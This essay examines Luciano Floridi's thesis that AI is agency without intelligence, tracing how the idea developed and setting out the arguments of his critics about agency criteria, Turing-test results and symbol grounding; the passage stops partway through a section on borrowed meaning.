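# Floridi's thesis that AI is agency without intelligence

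## What Floridi claims and how he came to it

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is agency without intelligence. In his view, programs such as ChatGPT act successfully, and improve at what they do, without understanding anything, so their makers have produced a new kind of agent but not a mind. He writes in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023): "We have decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". By intelligence he means understanding, reasoning and a grasp of meaning. Agency requires much less. A system has it if it interacts with an environment, can change state unprompted and can change its own rules of behaviour.

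Floridi, an Italian philosopher known mainly for his philosophy of information, taught at Oxford before becoming founding director of the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. He has sat on advisory bodies for Google, including its council on the right to be forgotten.

The programs at issue are large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text by having it repeatedly predict what comes next and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. To answer a question, the trained model predicts the first fragment of an answer, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. People disagree about whether any of this counts as understanding, and Floridi had worked out most of his answer before ChatGPT existed.

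### Agents without minds

The oldest part of the thesis dates from 2004, when Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders published *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argued that a system can count as an agent, even a moral one, without any mental states, provided it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi was still quoting the paper in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), for its claim that artificial agents are "able to perform morally relevant actions independently of the humans who created them". The idea of agency without a mind therefore predates today's chatbots by nearly two decades. The 2004 paper left open why an agent without a mind should do well at tasks for which people need intelligence.

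In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi placed such agents in a history of how humans understand themselves. Copernicus removed humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the biological kingdom, and Freud from the centre of the realm of rationality. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, removed it from the centre of the "infosphere", Floridi's word for the world of information and its processing. People now share the infosphere with artefacts that outperform them at a growing number of tasks.

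Some people misread this as a claim that machines now think. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the book, took Floridi for a believer in "true AI", and a two-minute BBC animation about the fourth revolution ended by equating being better at tasks with being better at thinking. Floridi rejected both readings in a newsletter article of spring 2015, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He wrote that machines do more and more things better than people by processing more data, but that this differs from thinking better in the way a dishwasher differs from a person washing the dishes.

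Floridi and Chiriatti applied the idea to language models in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could already write passable prose, and in their paper *GPT-3* they asked what one can infer from such prose about its source. They began with the example of a mown lawn, where nobody can tell from the grass alone whether Alice or a robotic mower called Ambrogio cut it. They called a question "irreversible" if, as with the lawn, the answer does not reveal what kind of thing gave it, and "reversible" if it does. They then discussed a mathematical test, a semantic test (the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers) and an ethical test, and concluded that GPT-3 is not designed to pass any of them. They still expected the cheap, industrial production of good text to have large consequences.

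The lawn analogy is a better argument than the tests because it holds however good the output gets, whereas a test that GPT-3 failed in 2020 gives little evidence about its successors. But the analogy shows only that good output cannot prove whether there was understanding behind it, so Floridi needs another argument for the "without intelligence" half of his thesis.

### The divorce

Floridi's best-known wording of the thesis before the editorial is in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022): "For the first time in human history, agency has irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence". Most of that essay, which attacks fears of superintelligence, reworks the 2015 newsletter article and Floridi's 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, *Should we be afraid of AI?* The Aeon essay begins with the same dark room and imagined monsters.

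The divorce metaphor seems to be a later addition. It does not appear in the 2015 article, which already has the fourth revolution and the dishwasher, or in the opening pages that the 2022 text takes from the Aeon essay. It is also absent from *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), a newspaper piece from January of that year in which Floridi attributed the success of smart machines to the fact that "we are making the world increasingly friendly to them". In March 2019 he wrote of "detaching" the ability to perform a task from the need for intelligence. The metaphor can be traced to that June, when Floridi, in the talk *A.I. in society* (2019), described AI as a divorce between success at solving problems and any need for intelligence in the solver. By April 2020 he had shortened this to "a divorce between agency and intelligence" in the abstract *What the Near Future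 of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2020), which reuses the title of the 2019 paper.

The 2019 and 2022 versions of the claim differ slightly. The 2019 version is that some tasks turn out not to need intelligence. A pocket calculator shows this for long division, and hardly anyone would object. The 2022 version is about agents and history, and it adds "irreversibly", for which the essay gives no separate argument. The more modest 2019 claim has good support, and much of the later controversy is about the bolder 2022 claim.

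### How a machine succeeds without understanding

The 2019 paper gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Floridi starts from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer research project, which gave the field its name and set the aim of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. He reads this aim as a counterfactual: the behaviour would take intelligence if a person did it, but this doesn't imply that the machine is intelligent. He first uses the example of a dishwasher to show that the same result can come from a different process. A dishwasher may clean the plates as well as he does, or better, but it does not clean them the way he does and needs no intelligence to do it.

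The second use explains why the different process works. In industrial robotics, an "envelope" is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can operate successfully. To automate dishwashing, engineers build a waterproof box around a few simple capacities rather than an android that stands at the sink. Inside the box, spraying hot water is enough. Floridi calls this *enveloping*, and he also sees it in warehouses laid out for robotic shelves and in the airport shuttle, which can drive itself because the airport is so tightly controlled. He thought the bus that serves his village, where there is snow and satellite coverage is missing, was most unlikely to become driverless.

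What enveloping does, more exactly, is trade one kind of demand for another. Floridi measures the *complexity* of a task by the computing resources it takes, in steps and memory, and its *difficulty* by the skill it takes. The two come apart:

| | Low difficulty | High difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | switching on a light | tying shoelaces, playing football |
| **High complexity** | washing dishes, playing chess | ironing shirts |

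Computers handle complexity very well and difficulty badly. So the way to automate a difficult task is to change the surroundings until the task is complex, even enormously so, but no longer difficult. Nike's self-lacing shoe of 2016 is an example. The designers put a sensor, a motor and a cable system into the shoe, which removed the need for a bow, so no robot had to learn to tie one.

Chess and football also illustrate two kinds of rules. The rules of chess are *constitutive*, meaning that they come before the activity and generate every legal move. The rules of football are *constraining*, meaning that they only limit an existing activity, kicking a ball. Where rules are constitutive, a program can produce its own training data by playing itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, without human games. It played 44 million games in nine hours, while a large 2018 reference collection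 drawn from the whole history of chess holds about 6.3 million. Floridi predicts that if people can turn a process into a game with constitutive rules, AI will become its best player in the world. Nobody knows such rules for the growth of a brain tumour, and perhaps nobody ever will, so AI has to learn from records of real cases, though Floridi allows that it may still outperform the experts.

This account explains dishwashers and chess programs well, but it fits LLMs less comfortably. Conversation looks much more like football than chess, since grammar limits what a speaker may say without generating the sensible things to say, and an LLM learns initially from text that people happened to write. In a later reply to the philosopher Massimo Durante, part of a symposium on the website Syndicate, Floridi still held that AI does remarkably well in "artificially constituted domains" and struggles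 in "naturally constrained ones". Natural language is an awkward exception to this pattern. A defender could answer that digitisation was the envelope, because so much human writing is already machine-readable that a program can work entirely within it. The 2019 paper's remark that information is increasingly "born digital" could support that answer, but the paper does not apply it to language models.

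### The editorial of 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Floridi's editorial followed on 10 March 2023 in *Philosophy & Technology*, a journal he edited, which received and accepted it on the same day. He begins with four old ideas: all texts are already in the dictionary, all words in the alphabet, all letters in digital code, and all the code in two states of an electromagnetic property. He calls the fifth idea revolutionary. AI, he writes, now manages those electromagnetic properties to process texts, often with results that nobody can distinguish from human work.

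Floridi then says flatly that LLMs "do not think, reason or understand" and that they have nothing in common with what happens in an animal or human brain. In his account, they statistically process the form of texts to do what people do by working with the texts' meaning. He argues for this only briefly. He cites the literature, shows a ChatGPT summary of the *Divine Comedy* that he rates above the work of a mediocre student, and then lists errors that he takes as evidence that the mechanism does not grasp content.

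Floridi therefore needs a better description of LLMs. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Floridi accepts the comparison only in part. He objects that real parrots have intelligence, which AI lacks, and, more importantly, that LLMs restructure their training material and synthesise new texts from it rather than simply repeating it. He finds them closer to a lazy student who takes a little from each of a dozen recommended references and hands in something coherent, without having understood much or added anything.

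Floridi's preferred image for LLMs comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which Renzo listens to a lawyer the way a gullible spectator watches a trickster stuff tow (coarse fibre) into his mouth and pull out endless ribbon. Floridi likes the translation "tape" for the ribbon because it recalls the endless tape of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. LLMs take in huge quantities of data and produce what looks to us like information, so anyone who needs the tape should look closely at how it was made. The image works as a warning to the spectator, but it describes the machine less accurately than the lazy student comparison does. The trickster had the ribbon all along and knows it, whereas an LLM makes its output from what went in, as Floridi had just insisted when he rejected the parrot comparison.

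After surveying practical consequences, from copyright to the low-paid workers in Kenya who labelled harmful content, Floridi turns to agency. His one-paragraph argument relies on a remark by a colleague, Vincent Wang, who had reminded him that ChatGPT improved greatly on GPT-3 through reinforcement learning, and that this is machine learning's approach to "solving agency". In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a score, and shifts towards outputs that score well. For ChatGPT, OpenAI based the scores on people's judgements of which answers were better. Floridi concludes that the new agency succeeds and can "learn" (the quotation marks are his) without being intelligent, unlike a sea wave, which also affects the world but cannot learn to do so better.

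He also claims that this agency is new to every culture in history. People have always lived with animals, and with what they took to be gods, angels, demons and ghosts, so anything they thought could act and adapt was either natural or supernatural. Now it can also be artificial, made by humans. Floridi says humans become "shepherds of AI systems", a joke on Martin Heidegger's "shepherds of Being", and gives the new condition a motto in what he calls high-school Latin, *Agere sine Intelligere*, to act without understanding.

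In the editorial, Floridi counts language among the tasks that need no intelligence, which he had not done in the earlier texts. This is a large step, because fluent conversation had long been the standard evidence for a mind, and Floridi himself had treated the Turing test as a low bar that no program could pass. He also now distinguishes artificial agents from waves by their ability to learn. His claim that this agency is new is less convincing. If reinforcement learning is what makes it new, it predates ChatGPT. AlphaZero had learned that way years before, and in the 2022 essay Floridi had already described its predecessor AlphaGo as "learning" from games against itself. The editorial does not mention enveloping, which he had used to explain why mindless machines succeed.

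The piece, which runs to seven pages including three screenshots and the references, defines neither agency nor intelligence. It cites the 2004 paper for agency. The reader has to infer what Floridi means by intelligence from the verbs he lists beside it (understand, reflect, consider, grasp) and from the Latin motto.

### After the editorial

Floridi has since tried to fill the gap. In a 2025 article he argued for the "multiple realisability" of agency, the view that quite different kinds of system can have agency, including ones without minds. He was also preparing a book, which Syndicate announced as *Artificial Agency: Explorations of a Post-AI Culture*.

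Mondadori published the book in Italian on 4 November 2025 under a different title, *La differenza fondamentale* ("The fundamental difference"). It has 416 pages, according to AOGOI's *Artificial Agency* (2026), an article from the Italian association of hospital obstetricians and gynaecologists. A Spanish translation, *Esto no es inteligencia*, followed in 2026, but an English edition does not seem to have appeared yet. In the Spanish version, Floridi (2026) says that all seventeen chapters had come out before in some form and that he revised them for the book. The chapter on agency without intelligence now fills more than forty pages, and the next chapter adds a conjecture that generative AI is inherently fallible. In the preface, he predicts that people will come to use "AI" as they use "HP" (horsepower), without expecting an engine to resemble a horse.

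Floridi makes the same argument in his lectures. The University of Bologna announced his seminar *The Post-AI Society*, subtitled "Power, Agency, and the Shape of the Future", for 12 June 2026. The abstract of an undated American lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, repeats the decoupling in almost the same words as the 2023 editorial, except that it denies LLMs "genuine reasoning" where the editorial denied that they reason. It also proposes asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether AI "really" thinks.

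## Agency: what counts as acting, and whether language models do it

Floridi's claim that LLMs are agents rests on the three criteria that he and Sanders set out in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They apply these to anything that has states, meaning the values its features have at a given moment, and rules that take it from one state to the next. An agent must have all three properties:

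- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the "transition rules" by which it changes state.

None of these mentions a mind. A wound-up clock has "autonomy" in this sense, which is much weaker than the sense in moral philosophy, where the word means something like governing oneself.

### Levels of abstraction

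Whether a system meets a criterion depends on how one describes it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, plus a statement of the feature it stands for. A driver needs only one observable for a traffic light, with the values red, amber and green, while an engineer building the light would want the wavelength.

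The choice of level of abstraction can make a system look more or less autonomous. A spectator at a chess match who could see each piece's column but not its row would think captures happened at random, because some of what determines them would be hidden. Similarly, a change counts as a response if its cause is among the observables, and as spontaneous if it isn't.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate adaptability with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, with coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it, and after a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the colours drawn, so Menace eventually stops losing.

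Someone watching a single game sees no change in how Menace plays, but over a tournament they would see it improve. At the tournament level, Menace is therefore adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees that the beads change but the procedure for using them does not. At this level the beads are part of Menace's state, so it is not adaptable and not an agent.

Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels suit a purpose better than others and people can compare them. For software, he and Sanders favour the level at which the code is hidden, since most users cannot read it. Applied to LLMs, that reason would oddly make agency depend on whether a developer publishes a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or keeps them secret, and a model surely doesn't stop being an agent when its weights are published. A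 better reason for preferring the outside view is that a reader can predict very little about what a model will do next from its billions of weights.

### From a wave to an AI agent

The table compares Floridi's sea wave with three artefacts. The observables are what a person could note from outside over about a day.

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sea wave** | yes | arguably | no |
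| **Thermostat** | yes | no | no |
| **LLM with fixed weights, answering one prompt** | yes | once started | doubtful |
| **AI agent with tools and memory** | yes | yes, within a task | yes |

The wave is arguably somewhat autonomous, since a swell keeps moving after the wind drops, but it lacks adaptability, the property Floridi picked out in the editorial. The thermostat does less on its own than the wave, because it switches the heating only in response to the temperature. Floridi and Sanders conclude that a hospital thermostat that also monitors the patients is not an agent either. It would become one only if it could also act unprompted and revise its own criteria for heating.

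An LLM does nothing until it receives a prompt. It then generates the whole answer without further input, so it is autonomous in the 2004 sense while it does so.

Adaptability is harder to attribute to a chatbot. In the editorial, Floridi cites reinforcement learning, which does change a model's weights, but this happens during training, and the weights normally stay fixed while the released model answers users. So it is the whole training set-up that adapts, including the scores and the program that adjusts the weights, and the chatbot is its product. The editorial treats the training set-up and the chatbot as one system.

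Yet a chatbot's behaviour changes within a conversation. A user can invent a word, define it, and find the model using it correctly ten messages later. The model's weights stay the same, but it receives the earlier messages again with each new one, so it applies the same rule to a longer text. The conversation plays the same role as the beads in Menace. A user who looks only at the latest question and answer sees the rule change, while an engineer who counts the whole text as part of the state sees it stay constant. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used this kind of contrast against Floridi and Sanders, applying their levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

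In the industry's sense, an AI agent is an LLM running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a program, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. If the agent can also save notes, its behaviour can change from one session to the next. For example, if it notes that a program crashes unless its parts start in a certain order, it will start them in that order next week. An engineer who can see the notes could still describe the underlying rule as constant, but that doesn't show that the agent can't adapt, because the same argument would deny adaptability to a person whose every synapse was visible.

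AI agents meet the 2004 criteria about as well as anything does, and a chatbot answering one question is a borderline case. Floridi's thesis fits the systems of 2026 better than it fits the ChatGPT he was writing about.

### The multiple realisability of agency

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if physically different kinds of thing can have it. The stock example is pain, which an octopus and a human might both feel despite having very different nervous systems. Floridi's 2025 article makes the same claim about agency, and the 2004 paper had already applied the same criteria to humans, animals, organisations and software. A company, for instance, deals with its employees and with other firms, makes internal changes, and revises its strategies, though few people would say it has a mind.

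The rival view is that AI is a new form of intelligence, the same as people's but in a different material. This view draws on the assumption that "acting intelligently requires being intelligent", as the lecture abstract from Moritz College of Law puts it. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi again uses the dishwasher example to reply that getting the same result as a person doesn't make a machine the same kind of entity. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli report in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that his chapter in their volume goes further, arguing that people should make agency central to their definition of AI.

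This argument is weak because it would work equally well for intelligence. If two very different processes can both count as acting because they get the same job done, a defender of machine intelligence can say the same about reasoning. Floridi avoids this by defining agency by what a system does and intelligence by how it does it. He may be right to do so, but then his conclusion follows largely from his definitions, since a definition of agency that doesn't require a mind will allow agents without minds.

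Most of his critics therefore criticize the definition. Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including Floridi's 2023 work, simply assumes that artificial systems can act. This objection is fair to the editorial but less fair to the 2004 paper.

### Earthquakes, pendulums and paint

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), the philosopher Maud van Lier argues that Floridi's concept of agency is far too broad. She quotes a passage in which Floridi and Sanders describe a human, Jan, as a system that affects its environment, and admit that on this description there is "no difference between Jan and an earthquake". If earthquakes are agents, she says, the word "agent" means no more than "cause" or "force".

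However, the passage is only a step toward Floridi and Sanders's definition. They then say that earthquakes hardly count as agents, conclude that the description leaves out too much, and add the three criteria to fix it. An earthquake shakes buildings, and it may seem to people on the surface to start unprompted, but it does not change the rules by which it shakes them. Van Lier also says that every artificial system already counts as an agent on Floridi's account, but the thermostat is a counterexample.

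Her worry has more force against some of Floridi and Sanders's other examples. They say that a swinging pendulum looks autonomous if one ignores gravity and air resistance. They call it adaptive if one includes air resistance, and interactive if one includes the whistling sound it makes. A whistling pendulum then seems to have all three properties, though they don't draw that conclusion. They do draw it for SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates dangerously, and count it as an agent at a level that includes the vibrations but leaves out how the paint works.

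The best defence is that a level of abstraction is justified only if it is useful. Treating a pendulum as an agent is not useful, because a short equation predicts its swing, but nobody has a short equation that predicts what an LLM will do. One could also save the criteria by tightening the notion of adaptability. Still, this defence changes the theory by making agency depend partly on which descriptions are useful. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* reads Floridi and Sanders in roughly this way, taking their moral agents to be systems viewed at a particular level of abstraction.

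Van Lier prefers a narrower concept, in which something is an agent only if some things are "up to" it. She applies it to self-driving laboratories, where an AI system designs experiments and a robotic platform carries them out. These laboratories do work that only researchers used to do, but within the limits of a robot arm and often by a method fixed in advance. She leaves open whether this is autonomy or just automation at a higher level. Whether anything is up to a system is a better question than whether it meets the 2004 criteria, but she doesn't yet answer it.

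### Whose action is it?

Van Lier also objects that an LLM does not write alone. Someone has to find the right prompt, judge the result and correct it, and that takes understanding. She borrows the philosopher Sven Nyholm's idea of a collaborative agent, in which a machine acts under human supervision. On this view, the user and the model together are the agent that produces a meaningful text. That agent is intelligent because the user is, so its writing is not a case of agency without intelligence.

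This was a good description of ChatGPT in 2023, but it fits AI agents much less well. Nyholm and his co-editors mention Anthropic's claim in 2025 to have an agent that could work autonomously through a whole workday, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A person still sets the task and may check the outcome, but the agent chooses its steps, reads the error messages and changes course without help. The person does not do this work jointly with the agent, just as a client who orders a kitchen and inspects it at the end does not build it jointly with the carpenter.

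Van Lier's claim was about the present and depended on human supervision, and she conceded that the model itself generates text without understanding. Once that supervision ends, her concession leaves her close to Floridi's position. All that remains of the objection is that people still supply the task and the standard of success.

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, makes a related argument by comparing AI systems to octopus tentacles. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles. When a tentacle fetches an object, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle meets all three of the 2004 criteria but still isn't an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. He thinks AI systems relate in the same way to their users,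 or to the wider social and technical system around them. He calls them "responsive and contested scaffolds", by which he means parts of the environment that people use for their purposes, which react somewhat independently, and whose actions are hard to attribute to anyone.

Floridi can reply that agents can contain agents. His criteria count both a company and its employees as agents, so they can count both an octopus and its tentacle, each at its own level. The tentacle may not be a clear case of an agent, though. Figà-Talamanca himself says that the central brain stores the memories of what the tentacles touch, so the tentacle is weakest on adaptability, where the LLM is also weak. He applies that criterion loosely, too. His example of an adaptive system is a self-driving car that changes its route around an obstacle, but a fixed rule for choosing routes would produce the same detour.

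The analogy is also weak because it is much less obvious what whole an LLM is part of. A tentacle belongs to one octopus, whose survival explains what the tentacle does, whereas millions of people with conflicting aims use the same LLM.

### Goals of its own

Neither reply addresses where an agent's goals come from. Figà-Talamanca cites a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues that sets three conditions for even minimal agency. The system must be distinguishable from its environment, be an active source of its interactions, and act according to a goal or norm that it generates itself. Bacteria meet these conditions, since they act to keep themselves alive. In a paper revised in March 2026, Barandiaran and Almendros deny that LLMs have the kind of self-directed goals that agency requires.

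Formosa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *AI and the Relationship Between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025). They argue that current systems stay within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", cannot authentically shape how they engage with the world, and cannot critically reflect on themselves. They allow that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency.

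"Pre-programmed" is a poor description of an LLM. Its developers choose a training objective, such as predicting text or earning high scores, but nobody writes down the aims the finished model pursues in a given task. An AI agent asked to repair a program sets itself intermediate goals that no one listed in advance. Floridi and Sanders also address goals in their 2004 paper, where they say that goal-directed behaviour can be added to the list of observables and that artificial agents can exhibit it as well as people can. They left it off so that their analysis would also cover groups and institutions.

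That answers a critic who says LLMs have no goals, but not one who says the goals aren't theirs. An AI system that abandons a repair halfway loses nothing, while a bacterium that stops looking for food dies. The disagreement is about whether agency requires a stake in the outcome. If it does, present AI systems are not agents, however long they work unattended. Floridi's definition has no such requirement, and I think the critics are using a different concept of agency more than proving his wrong.

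### Degrees of agency

It may be a mistake to treat agency as a yes-or-no question. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) instead describes systems by an agency profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. A thermostat would score low on nearly all of them. Giving an LLM tools increases its ability to affect the world directly, and letting it work through a long task may require more planning. The 2004 criteria are poorly suited to capturing such differences, because an email filter that learns its user's preferences and an AI agent that runs a software project can both meet them.

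Dung's account supports Floridi less than it seems to. If acting for reasons is one dimension of agency, and if reasons require some understanding, then a system without intelligence cannot have full agency, and the two are only partly separable. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, links them more closely, arguing that agency is central to how intelligence develops in both natural and artificial systems. Even if that is right, it would not refute Floridi's claim about existing LLMs, but it would give a reason to doubt that agency can keep growing without any intelligence.

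In the talk *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, Nyholm compares Floridi with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also defines AI in terms of agency. Nyholm thinks their views combine well but recommends a definition of AI that leaves open whether AI systems are agents in any significant sense. For example, one could define AI as technology that performs tasks for which people use their intelligence.

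Nyholm's advice seems the better policy. A program that sorts X-rays with fixed weights is clearly AI, but it may well fail the adaptability criterion. If AI is agency by definition, Floridi has to loosen the criterion or deny that the program is AI. He loses little by accepting the advice, since he can still argue that many AI systems are agents.

### Plants

Another question is whether agency without intelligence is new. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano raises the case of plants, which also solve problems. He suggests that whether this makes them intelligent probably depends on whether intelligence means only solving problems or also understanding and reasoning.

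Plants meet the 2004 criteria fairly well. They grow towards light, and many keep up a daily rhythm of leaf movements for a while in constant darkness. Some flower in spring only after a long spell of cold, so experience changes how they respond to the same daylight. If problem-solving is enough for intelligence, plants have it and LLMs have a good claim to it too. But Floridi holds that intelligence requires understanding, in which case agency without intelligence existed long before humans did.

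Floridi considers this agency new because it is artificial, but Menace, an artificial system made of matchboxes and beads, already met all three criteria at the tournament level in 1961. LLMs add range, since the same system can draft a contract, repair a program and hold a conversation, while Menace could play only one game.

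## Intelligence: the case that language models have none, and the case against

Floridi has two arguments that AI lacks intelligence, and the editorial does not distinguish between them. Events since 2023 have affected the two arguments very differently.

- *The argument from syntax*: LLMs process only the form of text. Intelligence requires a grasp of meaning. So whatever LLMs achieve, they achieve without any intelligence of their own.
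- *The argument from failure*: LLMs break down on trivial tasks. Anything that understood the tasks would not. So LLMs understand nothing.

The argument from failure depends on what LLMs can do in a given year. The argument from syntax doesn't mention performance at all.

### Failing the easy questions

In the editorial, Floridi asks ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, which is Laura, and gets an answer he calls "kindly idiotic". He also lists invented references, failures of simple logic and bad arithmetic, including wrong numbers in crochet patterns. He considers LLMs brittle because their performance collapses all at once when it fails. But he recognizes that his examples will not last. He compares such errors to "zero-day exploits", flaws that developers patch once they learn of them, and each patch weakens an argument that relies on errors.

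In the 2022 essay, Floridi compares the Turing test to a driving test. Alice is not a safe driver if she fails, but passing does not prove that she is one. On this view, passing the Turing test is necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence, and no program had yet passed. He had promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, by July 2018.

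Programs have since passed the Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026), first released in 2025, describes a test in which each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, some as judges and some as the human to be picked. The researchers told some of the programs to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang. When the programs used that persona, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% that guessing would give, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats. *Modern AI is often judged to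 be more human than actual humans* (Dolan 2026) gives the results as 59% for GPT-5 and 56% for LLaMa-3.1.

Floridi has some grounds to object. Most judges made small talk, and he had already complained about judges who ask a program whether it likes ice cream. GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% without the persona. Bergen himself, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. So the result is poor evidence that LLMs are intelligent. But Floridi had treated failing the test as a sign that a program lacked intelligence, and he can no longer use that argument against LLMs.

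Reasoning is a better test of intelligence than small talk. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) ask whether LLMs perform abduction, which is inference from an observation to a possible explanation, as from a wet lawn to rain. In one example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The LLM suggests that he slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped it, and it favours the slip. They argue that the LLM does not weigh the two explanations and only reproduces the way people usually write explanations. They write that an LLM "proves nothing", and they compare one that beats people at a reasoning test to a student who has seen many worked examples and gets lost when a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist.

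Later results count against both remarks. The test ARC-AGI-3 consists largely of unfamiliar twists. It puts a system into small game-like environments, where it must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The lower figure is fairer, because whoever adapted the set-up deserves some of the credit for the higher one. A defender of the student comparison could add that OpenAI had eight months to train its models on similar games.

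One piece of evidence against Floridi's thesis is an AI proof of a theorem that no one had proved before. On 26 October 2026, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on.

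That criticism fits Floridi's view that LLMs depend on human work. But human mathematicians also build on other people's results, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing. Floridi could also credit the proof checker, since he and his co-authors say that LLMs cannot verify anything without help from other systems. But a checker only rejects bad steps, so something else still has to find the good ones.

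This defeats the argument from failure. LLMs still make mistakes, some of them silly, but such mistakes alone were never strong evidence that they lack intelligence. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of AI cognition, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that hallucinations and planning errors often resemble human ones and don't rule out a mind.

### The room and the white puzzle

LLMs' successes don't weaken the argument from syntax, because it is compatible with their succeeding at any task. The argument goes back to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle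 argued that a computer running a program also only manipulates shapes by rule, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole room might understand even if the man in it doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

In the Public Seminar interview, Floridi calls Searle "absolutely right" that computers are syntactic engines, and he offers his own thought experiment. A person and an AI system sit on opposite sides of a transparent screen, on which the machine is assembling a million-piece jigsaw. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* gradually appear, and it seems that whoever is placing the pieces must know which blue is sky and which shape is a book. But every piece is white on the machine's side, and the machine fits them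 together by shape alone, through millions of trials.

In the 2022 essay, Floridi attributes nearly the same argument to people he considers mistaken. These "AItheists", as he calls them, reason that computers are Turing machines, that Turing machines are merely syntactic engines, and that syntactic engines cannot think. He objects to their conclusion that genuine AI is impossible and that there is nothing to discuss, because he considers it logically possible but "utterly implausible". But if every computer is a syntactic engine and no syntactic engine can understand, it is hard to see how genuine AI could be logically possible.

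### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) present the most careful version of the argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They address the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how symbols come to be about anything if a system handles them by formal rules.

They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable human writing and interprets it, which gives a set of propositions, P_human. On the LLM route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets the output, which gives another set, P_AI. The LLM's answer is sound if

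P_AI ⊆ P_human

or in words, if it contains nothing that a suitably idealised person could not have drawn from the writing. Anything extra is a hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot produced one when it told a customer about a refund policy that the airline did not have.

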